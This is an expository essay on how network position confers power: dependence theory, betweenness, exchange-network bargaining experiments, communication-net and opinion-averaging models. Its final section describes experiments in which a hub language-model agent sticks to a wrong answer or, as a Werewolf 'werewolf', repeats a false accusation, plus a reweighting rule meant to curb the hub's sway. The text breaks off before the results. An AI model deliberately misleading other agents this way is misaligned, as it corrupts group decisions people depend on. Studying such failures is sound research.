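# How structural position in networks and institutions confers power independent of an actor's goals

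## What it means for power to come from a position

A person has positional power when their place in a pattern of ties or rules lets them affect what other people get or do. People with this power often don't seem powerful. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality*, a textbook chapter by Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle, gives the example of a professor who wants the university's chancellor to pay for a new computer. The request must go through the department chair, then a dean, then an executive vice chancellor, and each of them could delay or stop it. Even if the chair took the job only because it was their turn, has no wish to run anything, and forwards every request the same afternoon, the professor still cannot reach the chancellor without the chair, and the request will have to wait if the chair goes on holiday.

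The chair's structural position is the chair's place in this pattern, described without reference to character or aims. A different chair in the same place could hold up the same requests. This kind of power is goal-independent, meaning that it remains when someone with different aims, or with none, takes over the position. The new occupant may use it differently, since an ambitious chair and a lazy one would treat the professor's request very differently. *Power and Counter-Power*, a paper on the political economist Susan Strange's work, explains that she used the similar term "structural power" for the power to shape the structures themselves. A chair with no say over the routing rules does not have structural power in Strange's sense.

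### Three kinds of network

A network consists of nodes and ties. A node is an actor, such as a person, a firm or a country, and a tie is a specified relation between two nodes. An actor's position in the network depends on which relation the ties stand for.

A dependency network maps who needs whom. If every home builder in a town borrows from the same loan agent and the builders have no ties to one another, the agent is a hub, a node with direct ties to many others that have few ties among themselves. A communication network maps who hears from whom. The professor, chair, dean, vice chancellor and chancellor form one, and so do two research teams whose only contact is a technician who works for both. The technician is a broker, a node that links otherwise unconnected groups. A decision network maps whose consent or vote settles an outcome. When a committee of five passes a motion by three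 votes to two, only the three who voted for it are pivotal, because changing any one of their votes would change the result.

The same person can hold quite different positions on the three maps. For example, a secretary may handle all of a committee's correspondence but have no vote.

### Getting one's way, or being able to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a long-running disagreement among theorists about what power is. Some define it as getting other people to do what one wants, and others define it as an ability or capacity to act.

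In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. That basis can be a position. One of Weber's examples is a big bank that could force other banks into a cartel although it has no right to give them orders.

In *The Concept of Power*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Someone on a street corner who orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they are already doing so. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn when they would have gone straight. Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities, $M = p_1 - p_2$, where $p_1$ is the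 chance of B's response if A acts and $p_2$ is the chance if A does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a presidential appeal on television and 0.1 without one, $M$ is 0.3.

Definitions of this first kind seem to require a will, which leaves open whether a thing without a will can have power. Dahl's measure is less strict than the wording of his definition, though. If a parent's request to mow the lawn always makes a son go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed at home, $M$ is −1, and Dahl noted that this is so whatever the parent intended.

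For the second group, power is a capacity that its holder may never exercise. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, treat it as a dispositional concept, like fragility, which a glass has even while it is unbroken. The political theorist Steven Lukes also came to define power as a capacity, and says he had earlier confused it with its exercise. Peter Morriss further separates ability, which is what someone could do in suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what someone can do as things actually stand. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls this distinction important, and it applies well to positional power. If a new rule sends requests straight to the dean instead of through the department chair, the chair loses ableness but keeps the same ability. French and Raven (1959), in *The Bases of Social Power*, explicitly separate having power from using it, defining a person's power as the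 greatest net influence that any possible act of that person could produce.

A serious objection to treating every advantageous position as a source of power is that the advantage may only be luck. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, trace this objection to Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. On Barry's account, power depends on how much opposition an actor can overcome, so if Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful. Dowding extended this idea to "systematic luck", which people have when their location in society gets them what they want without any action on their part. Dowding's main example is capitalists in a capitalist democracy. Dowding would distinguish power from luck by what happens when actors are challenged, since only the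 powerful can respond.

Lukes and Haglund answer that capitalists constrain politicians by going about their normal business, because governments' electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. They add that interests may coincide once by luck, but when they coincide year after year, the causes lie in laws and institutions, which differ between, say, Scandinavia and other capitalist countries. Dowding is right that someone who merely receives benefits, and whose conduct would change nothing for anyone, has no power. But capitalists have positional power because their conduct changes a good deal for governments, whether or not they have governments in mind.

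### Dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, thought that the sentence "X has power" was empty until one added over whom. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. Emerson therefore treated power as a property of the relation between two actors, and left personal traits out of the theory. The central principle is an equation:

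$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with B's stake in whatever A controls, and falls as B's alternatives improve, taking into account what B would have to give up to use them. Emerson left exactly how stake and alternatives combine to empirical research. A's power is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Because it is a potential, it becomes visible only if A demands something that B would rather refuse.

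The power of a position depends largely on what alternatives other people have. If the professor in the textbook example also held an appointment in the business school, the professor could send the request through that school instead. The chair would then have less power over the professor, even though the chair has done nothing and may not even know about the second appointment.

In Emerson's own example, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmates. They are equally keen to play, and they take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, without any of the children necessarily understanding why. This is a thought experiment, and it would take real experiments to show whether people behave this way. But it isolates the mechanism,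 because A's character and wishes don't change when C arrives.

The imbalance may not last. B can lose interest in playing or find other playmates, and if B makes friends with C, A's advantage disappears. B can also make the relation more valuable to A, for instance by giving A status. Or B and C can join forces and deal with A as a group, which takes away A's alternatives. Home builders facing a single loan agent have the same options, and Emerson saw the growth of organised labour as an example of joining forces.

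In $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence is determined only by what B wants and where else B could get it, so A's power over B by definition does not depend on A's goals. But B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B. Emerson called the difference between the two A's power advantage, and this does depend on what A wants. A loan agent desperate for business has a smaller advantage over the builders than one who hardly cares whether they borrow. The advantage is largest for someone who wants nothing from the people who depend on the position.

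### Betweenness

For communication networks the standard measure comes from Linton Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, who sorted out three decades of competing ideas about what makes a position central. One of these ideas is that a person on the path between two others can withhold or distort what passes along it. Freeman called this a potential for control, and measured it by betweenness, which is how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

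$$C_B(k) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}(k)}{g_{ij}}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $g_{ij}(k)$ is the number of those paths that run through $k$. The sum covers every pair that does not include $k$. A pair adds 1 to the sum when $k$ lies on the only shortest path between the two nodes, and 1/2 when $k$ lies on one of two shortest paths.

Take five people in a line, numbered 1 to 5, each of whom can speak only to immediate neighbours. Neighbours need no go-between, which leaves six pairs:

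| Pair | Who stands between them |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 3 |
| 1 and 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 |

Counting how many times each person appears gives scores of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 along the line. The highest possible score among five people is 6, and only the centre of a star reaches it. In a star, one person has a tie to each of the others, who have no ties to one another.

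Small changes to the ties can change these scores a lot. If persons 1 and 5 start talking to each other, the line becomes a ring and everyone scores 1. Person 3's score falls by three quarters because two other people started talking. Betweenness also need not match rank. The LibreTexts chapter describes a small hierarchy in which A has ties to B and C, B has ties to D and E, and C has ties to F and G. Counting the paths gives A, B and C a score of 9 each, so the two deputies stand between others as often as their superior does.

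The count gives every pair the same weight and assumes that messages take the shortest route, but some pairs may matter more than others, and messages may take longer routes. LibreTexts points out that two people whose path runs through a reluctant broker will probably use a longer path if they have one. The people in the line have no other path, so person 3 could cut the line in half. A high score for messages also doesn't guarantee bargaining power. If each of the five could make only one deal, person 3 would have to compete with person 1 for a deal with person 2, and with person 5 for a deal with person 4.

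### Testing whether the occupant's aims matter

Dowding defined power by imagining the actor unchanged while everyone else's preferences vary. To test whether a position's power is independent of its occupant's goals, researchers would instead need to vary those goals while everyone else stays the same. They can only approximate this test, because nobody can observe one position at one moment with two different occupants.

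One way to test whether power comes from a position is to assign people to positions at random. Ambition, intelligence and charm then differ between positions only by chance, so if the people in one position consistently do better, the position explains their advantage. Random assignment can rule out the possibility that they did better because they had unusual goals. But because participants in laboratory experiments mostly share an aim, such as earning money, it cannot show what someone with no aim would have received.

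Outside the laboratory, researchers can look at whether power passes to the successor when a position changes hands. This addresses the question more directly, but the results are harder to interpret, because organisations tend to choose successors who resemble their predecessors and much else often changes at the same time.

Researchers can also calculate power from the rules or the map alone, as with the five people in a line. The actors' aims cannot affect the result because the calculation does not include them. Freeman cites a study in which the geographer Forrest Pitts reconstructed the river routes of twelfth-century Russia to explain why Moscow, one of many hamlets, grew into a city. Pitts found that Moscow had been a major centre of that network. The result is suggestive, though it concerns a single city whose success was already known. A calculation can establish what a position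 offers, but it takes further evidence to show whether any occupant benefited from it.

### Having power, knowing it, using it and seeking it

The unambitious chair has power over the professor as soon as the rules route requests through the chair's office. The chair may not realize this until someone complains about a delay. Using the power would mean holding back a request, or hinting that they might. Seeking power, which people can do for years without ever having any, means acting to gain or keep it. The chair would be seeking it by campaigning for a rule that sends even more business through the office.

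In Emerson's playground example, A gains an advantage over B as soon as C arrives, without having sought it. A keeps making proposals as before, finds B agreeing to more of them, and learns only from this how much B will put up with.

Latent power is power that a position offers but nobody has yet used. Dahl, too, described the resources behind an actor's power as inert until someone exploits them. Yet these resources can affect people before anyone uses them. A professor who expects the chair to delay a request for a computer may never make one, and an observer who searched the chair's files for refusals would find none.

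## Bargaining experiments that assign people to positions at random

In the five-person line, person 3 has the highest betweenness, but persons 2 and 4 should do better if each person can make only one deal. Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi tested this in 1983 on an almost identical network. Their experimental method became standard, according to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of the field by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel.

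### The 1983 experiment

The experimenters randomly assigned each participant a position for the whole session. Any two people with a tie could divide a fixed number of points by exchanging offers and counter-offers until they agreed or time ran out. If they failed to agree, neither got any points from that tie. Each person could make only one deal per round. Participants could not see the shape of the network or anyone else's earnings. Neuhofer and colleagues explain that Cook's team withheld this information so that a wish for equal outcomes would have less effect on the bargaining.

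The line's four ties were worth 24 points each, and a fifth tie, between persons 1 and 5, was worth only 8. Everyone had two possible partners, so nobody could gain an advantage by having more partners than the others. But persons 1 and 5 each had one 24-point tie and one 8-point tie, while everyone else had two 24-point ties.

Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, reports what persons 2 and 4 earned per deal, and subtracting from 24 gives their partners' share:

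| Deal | Person 2 or 4 gets | The partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| With person 3 | 13.97 | 10.03 |
| With person 1 or 5 | 15.43 | 8.57 |

The gap in points is wider per round than per deal, because persons 2 and 4 seldom end a round without a deal. In a round where both make a deal, each earns about 14 or 15 points, and the other three earn 17 to 19 points in total, an average of roughly 6 each.

Cook's team also simulated this network and three larger ones, with 7, 10 and 13 people. In all four, the immediate neighbours of the person at the centre did best, taking between 15 and 20 of the 24 points in an average deal. In the five-person network, simulated bargainers in the strong positions took about 17 points from person 3, while human participants in the same positions took 14.

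### Same aims, different positions

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate a network's effect from the effect of the people in it, partly because their ties keep changing. Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015) point out in *Networks in the laboratory* that an experimenter who imposes the network can control for preferences and information. In the 1983 experiment, everyone bargained for points, and greedy or stubborn people were equally likely to land in any position. Chance could still put a group's toughest bargainer in position 2 for the whole session, so these differences even out only over many groups.

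A larger experiment by Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010), *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, got around this problem by giving people a new random position in each game, so the same person was well placed in some games and badly placed in others. Its 36 participants played 54 one-minute games for real money. In three networks with very unequal numbers of ties, where everyone could make just one deal, a position's share of its deals rose with its number of ties (a correlation of 0.59) and fell with its neighbours' number of ties (−0.60).

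Who held a position still made some difference. Across all 54 games, players who took longer to close their deals got larger shares, with a correlation of 0.67. So a position in these games had a value that did not depend on who held it, but patient players got more out of whatever position they had.

Two positions can be unequal even when they have the same number of partners. Cook and Emerson showed this in 1978 by giving all participants equally many partners and varying the value of the ties. In one kind of network every tie was worth the same, while in the other, deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the rest. Neuhofer and colleagues report that earnings differences shrank to a very low level in the first kind of network and persisted in the second.

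### An advantage that nobody has to notice

Every 24-point deal in the five-person network includes either person 2 or person 4. A round can have at most two such deals, and persons 1, 3 and 5 compete for them, so at least one of the three must go without. Someone who has just earned nothing will probably make a better offer next time. Persons 2 and 4 rarely earn nothing, so they can offer less.

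Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, simulated this with a simple rule. Actors who miss out in one round raise their offers in the next, and actors who made a deal lower theirs. The rule doesn't refer to the map of the network or to anyone's position in it, so Person 2 could follow it without working out why the offers keep improving. Similarly, in the playground example, A gains the upper hand over B without either child understanding why.

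Chakraborty and colleagues tested directly whether people need to see a structure for it to affect them. Their players could see only how many ties their neighbours had and the best offers available to those neighbours. In one network, two sets of three positions looked identical on the players' screens, because each position had six neighbours with seven ties each. But some of the other partners of the first set's neighbours had no one else to deal with, while those of the second set's neighbours belonged to a tightly knit group and had plenty of alternatives. The first set's average share of their deals was 35%, and the second set's was 57%. Only three games used this one-deal network, so the exact figures are rough, but the direction is what one would expect from the five-person line, where person 3 also bargained with people who could turn to someone with no alternative.

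People may use a positional advantage without meaning to, then, but this seems to apply only to some kinds of power. The sociologist Linda Molm compared the power to reward others with the power to punish them. Emerson had assumed that people with an advantage would use it, but in *The structural determination of power use*, Molm (1997) found that this held only for rewards. People in all positions rarely used punishments. This makes sense because when person 2 makes a deal with person 3, person 1 loses a reward as a side effect, whether or not person 2 thought about person 1, whereas punishing someone takes a separate decision. When Molm set up conditions in which a structural advantage led people to use either kind of power, the two had equivalent effects on the distribution of exchange.

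### Counting paths

A good bargaining position is one whose partners have few alternatives. Markovsky, Willer and Patton turned this idea into a number in 1988 with their graph-theoretic power index. It counts the paths that lead out from a person, adding those with an odd number of ties and subtracting those with an even number:

$$p_i = \sum_{k} (-1)^{k-1}\, m_{ik}$$

Here $m_{ik}$ is the number of paths of $k$ ties that start at person $i$ and have no one but $i$ in common. The signs alternate because a path of one tie leads to a possible partner, which is good for $i$, but a path of two ties leads to that partner's other possible partner, who is a rival. A path of three ties leads to someone who might draw the rival away, which is good for $i$ again.

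For the plain line, without the cheap tie between the ends, the count goes as follows:

| Person | 1 tie | 2 ties | 3 ties | 4 ties | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Person 2, for example, is tied to persons 1 and 3 and reaches person 4 in two steps and person 5 in three. Persons 4 and 5 mirror persons 2 and 1, so the scores along the line are 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. Under the theory, the person with the higher score should get more in a deal between two people. Person 3 has as many partners as person 2, but both of person 3's partners can instead deal with someone who has no other partner.

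Chakraborty and colleagues found correlations that fit the alternating signs. A player tended to do better with more partners, worse when those partners had more partners, and better when the partners' partners had more alternatives.

### Bonacich's measure

Power and centrality do often go together, and Bonacich wanted a single measure that covered both the usual case and the exception. In this measure a person's score depends on the scores of the people they have ties to:

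$$c_i = \sum_j (\alpha + \beta c_j)\, R_{ij}$$

$R_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 if they don't. The number $\alpha$ only sets the scale, while $\beta$ determines how much a neighbour's score counts and in which direction.

If people pass on messages, having well-connected neighbours helps, so $\beta$ should be positive. $\beta$ can then be the probability that someone who hears a message passes it on to any given contact. With $\alpha = 1$, a person's score is the expected number of messages they set off, directly and indirectly. But when a deal with one person rules out a deal with another, well-connected neighbours weaken a person's bargaining position because they can deal with someone else, so $\beta$ should be negative.

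In the five-person line, changing the sign moves the advantage away from the centre (all three rows use $\alpha = 1$):

| $\beta$ | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| −0.25 | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is easy to check. Person 1's only neighbour scores 2, so person 1 gets 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Person 2's neighbours both score 0, so person 2 gets 1 + 1 = 2. Person 3's two neighbours both score 2, so person 3 gets 0 + 0 = 0. These scores happen to match those of the path index.

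The middle row improves on the path index by placing person 3 above persons 1 and 5. Cook's team had expected all three to be equally weak, but in the experiment person 3 got 10 points per deal and the people at the ends got less than 9. Bonacich pointed out that the same ordering appeared in all four simulated networks.

The measure does worse on the seven-person network, in which a central person has three partners, each with one further partner. The centre, the partners and the outer people always score in the ratio 3:2:1, whatever the value of $\beta$. Yet in the simulation the three partners took about 15 points from the centre and 17 from the outer people. Bonacich got the right order only by counting the outer people towards their partners' scores but not the reverse, which he called an ad hoc solution. The path index ranks the partners highest without such an adjustment. Each partner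 has two paths of one tie. Both of their two-tie paths run through the centre, so only one counts, and for the same reason only one three-tie path counts. This gives the partners 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 and everyone else 0.

More generally, a researcher who chooses $\beta$ after seeing the results can fit a wide range of them. Bonacich accepted that different values can produce radically different rankings, but replied that centrality itself is ambiguous in this way. This reply works well for the laboratory, where the one-deal rule fixes the sign of $\beta$ before bargaining starts, but less well for data from outside it. Roy and Bonacich found that American railroads at the centre of the network of shared directors in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were not especially important, because power lay in separate communities of interest. This finding seems to call for a negative $\beta$,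 but no rule fixed the sign in advance.

### How large the advantage should be

The path index only ranks positions, but equi-dependence theory, which Cook and Yamagishi published in 1992, predicts how many points each will get. It builds on Emerson's principle and predicts that two people will agree on a split that makes them equally dependent on each other, so each gains the same amount over their best alternative. Suppose A and B are dividing 24 points, and B could get 6 elsewhere while A could get nothing. The deal is worth 18 points more than their combined alternatives, so each gains 9, and B ends up with 15 and A with 9.

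By this reasoning, person 2 in the plain five-person line ends up with almost all 24 points. If persons 2 and 4 split equally with persons 1 and 5, person 3 gets nothing and would gladly offer person 2 a share of 13. Person 1 then has to match the offer or go without, person 3 can raise it again, and the bidding continues. If three people all have ties to one another, the theory predicts no stable outcome, because whoever misses out can always tempt one of the other two away.

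Real bargainers rarely agree to such extreme splits. Chakraborty and colleagues calculated that, under the theory, one side should have taken almost everything in at least 30 deals in the one-deal networks with very unequal numbers of ties. Only 10 deals gave one side more than 90%. Over all 54 games, the average split was about 60:40, and a third of the 1,271 deals were exactly equal. When Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, equi-dependence came ninth.

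The first theory started from the chance of being left without a partner. In a line of four people, everyone scores 1 on the path index, so nobody should have an advantage. But if everyone picks a partner at random, the two people in the middle pick each other a quarter of the time, leaving the two at the ends with nobody to deal with. Otherwise everyone can find a partner. The people in the middle are therefore certain of a deal, while those at the ends have a three-in-four chance. Markovsky and colleagues called such networks weak-power networks and distinguished them from strong-power networks like the five-person line, where people in the best positions can take much more.

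The theory uses the idea of resistance to convert these chances into points. People resist an offer more when it falls far short of the best they could hope for, and less when having no deal would leave them much worse off. The predicted deal is the one that both sides resist equally (Emanuelson 2005). Someone at real risk of being left without a deal has less reason to hold out, and so settles for somewhat less than half.

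Large positional advantages therefore need rather special networks. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) links strong power to the presence of people who have only one possible partner and to the absence of triangles, which means that a person's possible partners cannot deal with each other. Both features stop the weaker parties from going elsewhere. Neuhofer and colleagues also cite work showing that power differences shrink as a network fills up with ties.

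### What makes the advantage smaller

The one-deal rule accounts for much of the advantage that some positions have in these experiments. In an earlier session, Chakraborty and colleagues let people make as many deals as they had ties, and 82% of the deals were equal splits. In another test, everyone had the same number of ties, but half the players could make one deal and half could make three. In deals between the two groups, the one-deal players got 57% of the amount being split. A player who needs to make three deals is less free to turn a partner down than a player who needs to make one.

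People in weak positions can also join forces, which Emerson had listed as a way to reduce an imbalance of power. Cook and Gillmore let two weak people in a three-person network form a coalition against the strong one. Coalitions formed more often when the imbalance was greater, and the strong person and the coalition then earned almost the same. The strong person's aims and skill had not changed, but the coalition had removed the advantage of being able to choose between two partners.

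Much of ordinary life involves favours rather than negotiated deals, as when one colleague helps another without knowing whether the help will be returned. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, predicted that people would use power less in this kind of exchange, and their experiment supported some of their specific predictions. Summing up the wider research programme, Molm (2003), in *POWER, TRUST, AND FAIRNESS*, reports that exchanging favours leads people to use power less and trust each other more than equivalent negotiations do. The 1983 results therefore probably overstate how much a similar position would be worth among friends or colleagues.

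A sense of fairness and stubbornness also limit the advantage. In 36 of the 54 games that Chakraborty and colleagues ran, time ran out while two neighbours could still have made a deal, presumably because they couldn't agree on a split. People also grow attached to partners. Lawler and Yoon found that after repeated successful deals, participants would stay with a partner even when a better alternative existed. Hiding everyone's earnings, as the 1983 experiment did, excludes some of these motives, which helps isolate the effect of position but makes the results less applicable to situations where people can see what others earn.

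### Credit and blame

Participants often attribute the effects of a position to the character of the person who holds it. *In the eye of the beholder* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 2003) found that people who negotiated exchanges thought their partners less fair, and viewed their motives and traits less favourably, than people who exchanged favours. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, those who negotiated also held their partners more responsible for the outcome, even when it was the same in both kinds of exchange.

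People can also mistake a powerful person's structural advantage for competence. Troyer and Lovaglia (2005), in *Influence Over Observers of Structural Power*, describe earlier research in which people expected someone who had used a structural advantage to be more competent at a later, cooperative task. When positions are assigned at random, such an advantage is no evidence of competence. These findings are a reason for caution outside the laboratory, where witnesses who describe a powerful person's cunning or ability may partly be describing the position.

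### Independent of which aims?

Everyone in these experiments was trying to earn points, so the results show that the advantage didn't depend on differences in aims, but they don't show that someone who wanted nothing would have earned as much. Bonacich's simulated actors don't settle this either. They have no aims in the ordinary sense, but they follow a rule of lowering their offers after a success, which makes them behave as if they wanted more.

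A participant in position 2 who doesn't care about points and insists on equal splits would earn 12 points per deal instead of 14 or 15, so the extra earnings depend on the occupant being willing to take them. But in any round in which person 2 makes a deal with person 3, person 1 loses the chance of a 24-point deal and has only the lower-value tie to fall back on, even if person 2 chose person 3 by tossing a coin.

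## Who steers a group: communication experiments with people and with language models

Communication experiments come closer than the bargaining experiments to showing what power a position gives someone with no goals, because a person who only passes on messages still affects what other people know. In recent experiments, researchers have filled every position with copies of the same language model. They have also put a prewritten sentence in one position and counted how many answers from the other positions changed.

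### Passing notes around a group

Around 1950, the psychologist Alex Bavelas and his colleagues at MIT ran what Kosfeld, in *Economic Networks in the Laboratory*, describes as perhaps the earliest network experiments. Every member of a group held a card with several symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all the cards, and the group had to find out which. Members could write notes only to the people the experimenters had connected them to.

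In his doctoral thesis, *Some effects of certain communication patterns upon group performance* (1949), which Bavelas supervised, Leavitt compared four patterns of ties among five people. The circle, chain and wheel are the ring, line and star under other names. In the fourth pattern, the Y, persons 1, 2 and 3 form a line, and persons 4 and 5 are each tied only to person 3. Five groups of undergraduates worked in each pattern, and each group solved fifteen problems.

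Groups in the wheel and the Y finished fastest, sent the fewest notes and made the fewest mistakes. Wheel groups had a definite leader and circle groups had none. Across the patterns, people in the most central positions became leaders and people at the edges became followers, although the experimenters had set only the ties between them. Members of circles and chains reported high satisfaction on average, and Kosfeld notes that only the people at the centre of the wheel reported more.

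Ties alone could produce a leader. In the wheel, the four outer people can write only to the person at the centre, who is therefore the first to learn what is on all five cards, and the others have to wait for the answer. This would happen even if that person had no wish to lead.

In principle, the puzzle is no easier in a wheel than in a chain or a circle, because eight notes are enough in all three. In the wheel, four notes bring the cards to the centre and four carry the answer back. In a chain, eight are enough if people add their own card to whatever they pass on, and the same method works in a circle, which has all the ties of a chain plus one more. Yet circle groups sent many notes and worked erratically. They first had to settle who would collect the cards, whereas in the wheel the ties already determined who would do this.

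Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, examined both how a group organises itself and how well it performs. They saw the MIT design as a prototype of situations in government and business where people have to assemble information, reach a decision and issue orders. The circle's difficulty was clearly one of organisation, since a circle could use any procedure that a chain could. A circle group could overcome it by choosing someone to collect the cards, but that person's influence would last only as long as the others went along. The person at the centre of a wheel needs no such agreement, because the outer people have nobody else to write to.

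### Averaging opinions

The card puzzle has an answer that anyone can check after seeing all the cards. More often, people hold uncertain estimates and adjust them as they hear from others. In the standard model of this process, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

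Here $b_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight $i$ gives to $j$. Each person's weights sum to 1.

Suppose five people in a wheel are estimating how many sweets are in a jar. The person at the centre guesses 100, and the others guess 10, 20, 20 and 30. Everyone gives half the weight to their own opinion and divides the other half equally among the people they are tied to.

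1. In the first round, the centre combines 100 with the others' average of 20 and moves to 60. The others combine their own guesses with the centre's 100 and move to 55, 60, 60 and 65.
2. In the second round, the others' average is 60, so the centre stays where it is. The others move to 57.5, 60, 60 and 62.5.
3. The remaining gaps halve in every later round, and everyone ends up at 60.

The wheel's result is half of the centre's guess plus an eighth of each of the others' guesses, or 50 + 10 = 60. In a circle, the same procedure would produce the plain average of the five guesses, which is 36.

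This split follows from a general rule. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, show that when ties run both ways and people attend equally to everyone they have a tie to, a person's long-run weight is proportional to their number of ties. The centre of the wheel has four of the eight tie-ends and therefore half the weight. The paper also measures how much independent information the group's final opinion contains:

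$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

In this formula, $d_i$ is person $i$'s number of ties. The result is the number of independent, equally reliable opinions whose plain average would be as accurate as the group's estimate. For the wheel it is 8² divided by 4² + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is 64/20, or 3.2. The same calculation for all four of Leavitt's patterns gives:

| Pattern | Highest betweenness | Largest long-run weight | Independent opinions |
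|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1/5 | 5 |
| Chain | 4 | 1/4 | 4.6 |
| Y | 5 | 3/8 | 4 |
| Wheel | 6 | 1/2 | 3.2 |

The behaviour of Leavitt's groups mostly followed the same order, from the leaderless circle to the wheel. The two measures of centrality differ in the chain, where person 3 has the highest betweenness but shares the largest weight with persons 2 and 4.

The wheel did well on the card puzzle but comes last here. In the puzzle, the centre could pass on the contents of every card intact. When people average their opinions, the centre's error enters everyone else's opinion and then returns to the centre as apparent confirmation. Adding members hardly helps, because a wheel with $n$ members is equivalent to $4(n-1)/n$ independent opinions, which is always less than four. This fits the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson's finding that averaging leads a large society to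 the truth only if no individual remains too influential as the society grows.

These calculations leave out everyone's aims, but they assume everyone is equally reliable. If the centre were much better informed, giving it half the weight could make the group more accurate.

### Agents that read only part of what reaches them

Software developers now often have several copies of a language model work together. Each copy, or agent, has its own instructions and private information, and reads messages from other agents. DeGroot's model assumes that agents take in everything that reaches them, but a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish what an agent could read from what influences it.

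In their model, an agent pays more attention to sources that are central in the network. They measure this with Katz-Bonacich centrality, a relative of Bonacich's measure in which well-connected neighbours raise a score:

$$\pi^\top = \frac{1-\zeta}{n}\,\mathbf{1}^\top (I - \zeta W)^{-1}$$

A source's score is the chance that a walk through the network stops there. The walk starts at a random agent. At each step, it moves with probability $\zeta$ to one of the sources that the current agent reads, and otherwise stops. In a five-agent star with $\zeta = 0.6$, the hub scores 0.425 and each of the others about 0.144. With $\zeta = 0$, the walk never moves, so every agent scores 0.2.

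The share of agent $i$'s attention that goes to source $j$ then depends on an attention width, written here as $\tau$:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{(W_{ij}\pi_j)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k (W_{ik}\pi_k)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose an agent has three sources, with $W_{ij}\pi_j$ values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a width of 1, they get 50%, 30% and 20% of the agent's attention. At a width of 10, the shares are almost equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%. At a width of 0.1, the top source gets more than 99%.

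The program that runs the experiment never shows this number to the language models. It uses the shares to choose which messages to show each agent, starting with the largest share and stopping once the total reaches 90%. At a width of 0.1, the agent in this example would read only one source.

If attention is narrow enough, everyone else reads only the hub, and the hub reads only one other agent. The long-run weight then concentrates on those two, so the group has the equivalent of about two independent opinions, whatever its size. Liu and colleagues calculated the effective number of opinions for several kinds of 12-agent network. With narrow attention, it fell to between 2.8 and 6 in networks with hubs but stayed at 12 in a network where every agent had the same number of ties.

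In one test problem, a research team has to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. Everyone knows that Maple Lodge is the official safe site. The hub also knows the chemical cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, a second agent knows the road to Maple Lodge has washed out, and a third knows Cedar Station has a working radio. A fourth agent has no extra information. With narrow attention, the fourth agent read only the message in which the hub mentioned the cloud and voted for Maple Lodge, and the fourth agent voted the same way. With wide attention, it read all three messages and correctly chose Cedar Station. The hub's report about the cloud was true, but the fourth agent went wrong with narrow attention because it didn't hear about the road.

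### A wrong answer at the hub

The problem about the spill comes from HiddenBench, a set of puzzles that a group can solve only by pooling its members' clues. In the main tests, Liu and colleagues had the agent at the hub stick to a wrong answer and ignore everyone else. They also used a version of the party game Werewolf, in which one agent is secretly the werewolf and each of the others holds a true clue to its identity. The werewolf sat at the hub and kept making the same false accusation. All the agents were copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

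They then tried to undo the hub's advantage with a rule that reduces the weight of sources that get too much attention. Each source has a penalty, which starts at 1. After every round, the program multiplies the penalty by the total attention the source received, scaled so that the average is 1. In the next round, it divides the source's weight by the penalty before working out the shares again. If a hub received four times the average, its weight would be cut to a quarter. The penalties stop changing when every source gets the same total attention.

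The smaller groups give the fullest comparison. The percentages show how often the group reached the right answer at widths of 0.1 and 10:

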